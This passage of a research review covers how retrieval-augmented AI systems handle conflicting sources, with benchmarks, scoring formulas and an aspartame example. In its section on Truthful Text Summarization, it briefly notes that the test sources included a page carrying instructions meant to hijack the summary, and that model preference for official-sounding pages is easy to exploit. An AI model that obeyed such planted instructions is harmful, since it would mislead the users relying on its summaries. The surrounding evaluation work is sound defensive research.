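To test whether a model suits its answer to the kind of disagreement, Cattan and colleagues define an expected response for each kind and use a language model to judge whether an answer follows it. The judge agreed with people on 89 of 100 examples. The table gives the percentage of suitable responses from Gemini 2.5 Flash in its reasoning mode. In the last two columns, the model either identified the kind of disagreement itself before answering or received the correct label from the researchers.

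| Kind of disagreement | Expected response | No guidance | Model identifies the kind | Researchers supply the kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | A direct answer without added doubt | 78.4 | 74.7 | 90.1 |
| Complementary information | One answer that combines the parts and doesn't present them as a debate | 83.3 | 83.3 | 94.7 |
| Conflicting opinions or research | A neutral summary of the different sides | 36.2 | 73.3 | 87.9 |
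| Outdated information or misinformation | The most recent or reliable answer | 74.2 | 75.8 | 80.3 |

Without guidance, the model handled conflicting opinions and research much worse than anything else. Cattan and colleagues read a sample of the failures and found answers that gave only one side, or gave several but leaned heavily towards one. Across all the questions, the sources supported about 96% of the sentences in the model's answers, so a check on factual support alone would have missed the problem.

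The improvement from 36.2% to 87.9% shows that the model can write a balanced summary when it is told that one is appropriate, but not that a search assistant could do so unaided. A label such as "conflicting opinions" practically specifies the kind of answer the judge will reward, and in real use nobody supplies one. Gemini 2.5 Flash identified the right category for 65.3% of the questions, the highest figure among the five models tested.

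Misidentifying the category can make answers worse. On questions with no disagreement, asking the model to identify the category first lowered its score from 78.4% to 74.7%. Models often hedged on these questions or mentioned several possible answers even though the sources agreed. A system that always looks for disagreement may therefore present settled facts as disputed.

Later methods build similar steps into the system. The prompt in *From Evidence to Judgment* (2025) has the model judge whether each document supports an answer, name the kind of conflict, and plan its response before writing it. It also instructs the model not to refuse because of disagreement alone if it can give a grounded answer that explains the conflict. *EvidentialRAG* (2026) labels its conflict questions by whether a responsible system should answer directly, explain the disagreement, or abstain.

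Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2025) note in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* that a system may face an ambiguous question, misinformation and irrelevant pages at once, while earlier research mostly studied these problems separately. A method that handles only one of them could make another worse. For example, a filter that removes contradictory pages as noise might also remove one side of a real debate. *ConflictRAG* (2026) suggests that this is why Self-RAG, a system with such a filter, answered 47.8% of questions correctly on a set with conflicting evidence, slightly below the 49.2% of an ordinary system.

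*ConflictRAG* also found that style can affect the evaluation of these methods. Its system adds structured notes about conflicts to its answers and outperformed the alternatives by 5.3 to 6.1 percentage points on three sets of questions. When the researchers removed the notes, the share of answers that the grading model marked correct fell by 2.2 to 2.5 points. The notes may have contained useful information, but the model may also have given higher grades to answers that looked well organised.

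### Measuring whether an answer admits disagreement

Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026), in *ConflictScore*, measure how well a longer answer reflects disagreement among its sources. A language model splits the answer into single claims, then labels every document as supporting, contradicting or irrelevant to each claim. The first of their two scores counts the disputed claims:

conflict count = (claims with both supporting and contradicting documents) ÷ (all claims)

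The second calculates the following ratio for each claim and averages it over the whole answer:

conflict ratio = (contradicting documents) ÷ (supporting + contradicting documents)

Lower scores are better on both measures. In the paper's example, four of an answer's six claims have documents on both sides, so the conflict count is 0.67. The same answer would get a perfect score on FActScore, an older measure, because each claim has at least one supporting document.

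A document that supports part of a claim counts as supporting it. This rewards a sentence such as "Some studies link aspartame to cancer, but others find no link", since documents on either side support part of it. Some documents would contradict the sentence "Aspartame causes cancer".

Neither score measures whether an answer is right. If every document contradicts a claim, the conflict count treats the claim as undisputed, but the conflict ratio gives it the worst possible score. The conflict ratio also favours whichever side has more documents. A claim with nine documents for and one against scores 0.1, and the opposite claim scores 0.9, even if the nine are copies of a rumour and the tenth is a careful review. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their method treats all documents as equally reliable.

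They used the scores to test whether instructions help. Three models wrote short reports from the conflicting pages for 100 ConflictingQA questions. A request to be cautious and consider all perspectives lowered GPT-5.4 Mini's conflict count only from 0.513 to 0.504, and detailed rules about hedging and attribution lowered it to 0.502. For Qwen3-32B, the detailed rules raised the count from 0.539 to 0.558.

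The prompts may have worked better than these figures suggest. Detailed rules about attribution encourage a model to write that one source reports a link and another reports none. The method can split this into two one-sided claims and penalise both, although most readers would consider the passage balanced. Liu and colleagues raise this possibility and describe the results as suggestive.

Telling a model where its answer conflicts with the sources seems to work better than a general instruction to pay attention to the evidence. The researchers tried both on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions in which each question has one correct option. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 89.0% when it answered again after seeing which of its claims were in dispute. The general instruction raised it only to 86.8%. Where the method had detected a conflict, the model corrected 37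 of 50 wrong answers on the second attempt and changed 5 of 171 right answers to wrong ones. Some of this gain could come from simply answering twice, because the researchers didn't test a second attempt without information about conflicts.

One reported error shows that a model can notice that sources disagree and still side with the wrong ones. The model correctly answered that chewing gum isn't illegal in Singapore, where the law restricts its import and sale. It then changed its answer because several seemingly authoritative pages said that chewing it was illegal.

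### Giving the model background on its sources

Ge and colleagues tested whether information about publishers would help a model decide which pages to believe. Their collection, CONFACT, contains 611 claims, taken from fact-checking datasets, for which a Google search returned both supporting and refuting pages. One claim was that the footballer Paul Pogba had retired from international football over remarks by the French president. Iran's Mehr News Agency reported this as news, while the BBC reported that Pogba called it "total fake" and planned legal action.

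For each publisher, the researchers looked up its rating on Media Bias/Fact Check. They then used the information at one of three stages. They could drop pages from unreliable publishers, add credibility to each passage's ranking score, or place a description of the publisher beside the passage when the model answered. The ranking formula was:

ranking score = relevance + β × credibility

The constant β sets how much credibility counts. The table gives macro-F1 scores for two models that answered directly. Macro-F1 averages a model's performance on true claims and on false ones, so a model can't do well by always giving the same answer.

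| Use of source background | LLaMA-3.1 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.1 | 70.8 |
| Dropping unreliable publishers | 66.3 | 71.0 |
| Adding credibility to the ranking | 62.8 | 67.8 |
| Describing the publisher beside each passage | 68.0 | 73.1 |

Only the descriptions beside the passages clearly helped, raising scores by about two points. The paper's text mentions a ten-point gain for LLaMA-3.1, but its results don't show that gain for the same way of answering. Ranking by credibility lowered scores, probably because reputable pages don't always address the claim.

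Accuracy is misleading here because about 80% of the claims are false, so a model could reach 80% accuracy by rejecting every claim. Answering from each passage separately and taking a majority vote did almost exactly this. Its accuracy was 79.5% to 79.9%, among the highest in the study, but its macro-F1 was only about 46.

The researchers also had a language model search for information about publishers that Media Bias/Fact Check doesn't cover. The searches gave no consistent advantage over using the website's ratings alone. For a small local outlet or a new blog, the model may have no reliable background information.

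CONFACT's claims have definite answers, and many are rumours that fact-checkers had already examined. A publisher's record is a reasonable guide to whether an event happened. It probably helps less with aspartame, where reputable publishers accurately report different studies.

### Rewarding sources that agree for good reasons

Models' preference for official-sounding sources is easy to exploit, and telling them not to favour any source did little to change it. In *Incentive-Aligned Multi-Source LLM Summaries*, Jiang, Feng and Mehta (2025) propose Truthful Text Summarization (TTS), a method that ignores reputation and scores each page by how well its claims match those of other pages.

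TTS first summarises the other pages and splits that summary into claims. Because the page under assessment has no part in writing these claims, its author can't choose the test. A model then records whether each page supports or contradicts each claim, or doesn't address it. Simple agreement would reward a group of pages that all said the same thing regardless of the facts, so the method subtracts the agreement that would occur anyway:

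score = (agreement on the same claim) − (agreement when the claims don't match)

Suppose two careful pages take the same side on 9 of 10 claims. When the method compares one page's position on each claim with the other page's position on a different claim, their positions match 5 times in 10. The score is 0.9 − 0.5, or 0.4. If both pages contradict every claim, their positions always match in both comparisons, so the score is 1 − 1, or 0. The system drops pages that score below a threshold (0.06 in the main experiments) and writes the final summary from the rest.

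Jiang, Feng and Mehta prove that, under their assumptions and with enough claims, an author gains most by researching the claims and reporting them honestly. The reward is a place in the summary. Tone, references and official-sounding names add nothing to the score unless they change which side a page appears to take. This is close to what the argument against style supports. However, the labels don't record hedging, so "may cause cancer" and "causes cancer" can count as the same position.

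In tests on questions from Google users, 25.1% of ordinary summaries contained the right answer, compared with 38.6% of those that kept only claims most sources supported and 72.3% of those from TTS. On a second set covering topics such as news and drugs, TTS raised the figure from 15.6% to 77.1%.

These conditions were easy for the method because a language model had written the sources. For each question, it wrote four faithful paraphrases of the correct answer, one very brief correct page, one deceptive page and one page containing instructions meant to hijack the summary. The four paraphrases came from the same text, so they were bound to agree. Some of the benefit probably came from removing the hijacking page, which a simpler filter might also have caught.

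The proofs assume that pages make errors independently and that the other pages are informative on average. Copied articles break the first assumption. If several websites republish one false article that supports some claims and denies others, the copies' positions match far more often on the same claim than across different claims, so the copies can outscore careful pages that disagree on details. Reworded copies would be especially hard to filter out.

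The method also assumes that each claim is either correct or incorrect, which doesn't suit questions of opinion. Even on scientific questions, a page about a good new study could score poorly because older pages contradict it. TTS is also expensive to run. With seven sources, it used about 174,000 input tokens and cost roughly seven cents per question, so the researchers suggest running it on a sample of searches to build up sources' reputations over time.

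### Three answers about aspartame

Suppose someone asks whether aspartame causes cancer, and the search returns the pages and reviews described at the start. A system could give a single verdict:

> No, aspartame does not cause cancer.

This answer is short and probably close to the truth at ordinary levels of consumption. But it omits the French study and doesn't indicate how confident the reader should be. This format is also the most sensitive to how sources are worded. If the model is close to switching from "no" to "yes", a few confident sentences on one page could reverse the answer.

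A two-sided summary avoids that:

> Sources disagree. Some link aspartame to a higher risk of cancer, citing a large French study. Others, including regulators, consider it safe.

Each sentence is accurate, and *ConflictScore* would probably rate the answer well. But the reader can't tell whether the evidence is evenly divided, and the answer omits that part of the apparent disagreement comes from sources addressing different questions.

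The third answer weighs the evidence and keeps the uncertainty:

> Aspartame probably doesn't cause cancer at the amounts most people consume. A French study of about 103,000 adults found a cancer rate roughly 15% higher among people with a higher intake, but this kind of study can't prove that aspartame was the cause. A pooled analysis of earlier research found no detectable link between cancer and artificial sweeteners as a group. In 2023, one expert body classed aspartame as "possibly carcinogenic", a label that describes how strong the evidence is that it could cause cancer at all. Another considered normal consumption and found the evidence of a link "not convincing".

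This answer gives the reader a conclusion and the means to question it, but it is harder to produce. A model limited to the two short passages in ConflictingQA couldn't have written it, because they mention neither the pooled analysis nor the 2023 findings. The answer also leans towards one side, so a judge following the rules for conflicting research in Cattan and colleagues' test might mark it down. The judge would be right to do so if the question were about values.

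A developer could check whether a system produces the third kind of answer by editing the pages it reads. If a news story about the French study changes "suggests" to "proves", the conclusion should stay the same, because the study is no stronger. If the story instead reports a large randomised trial with the same result, "probably not" should change.
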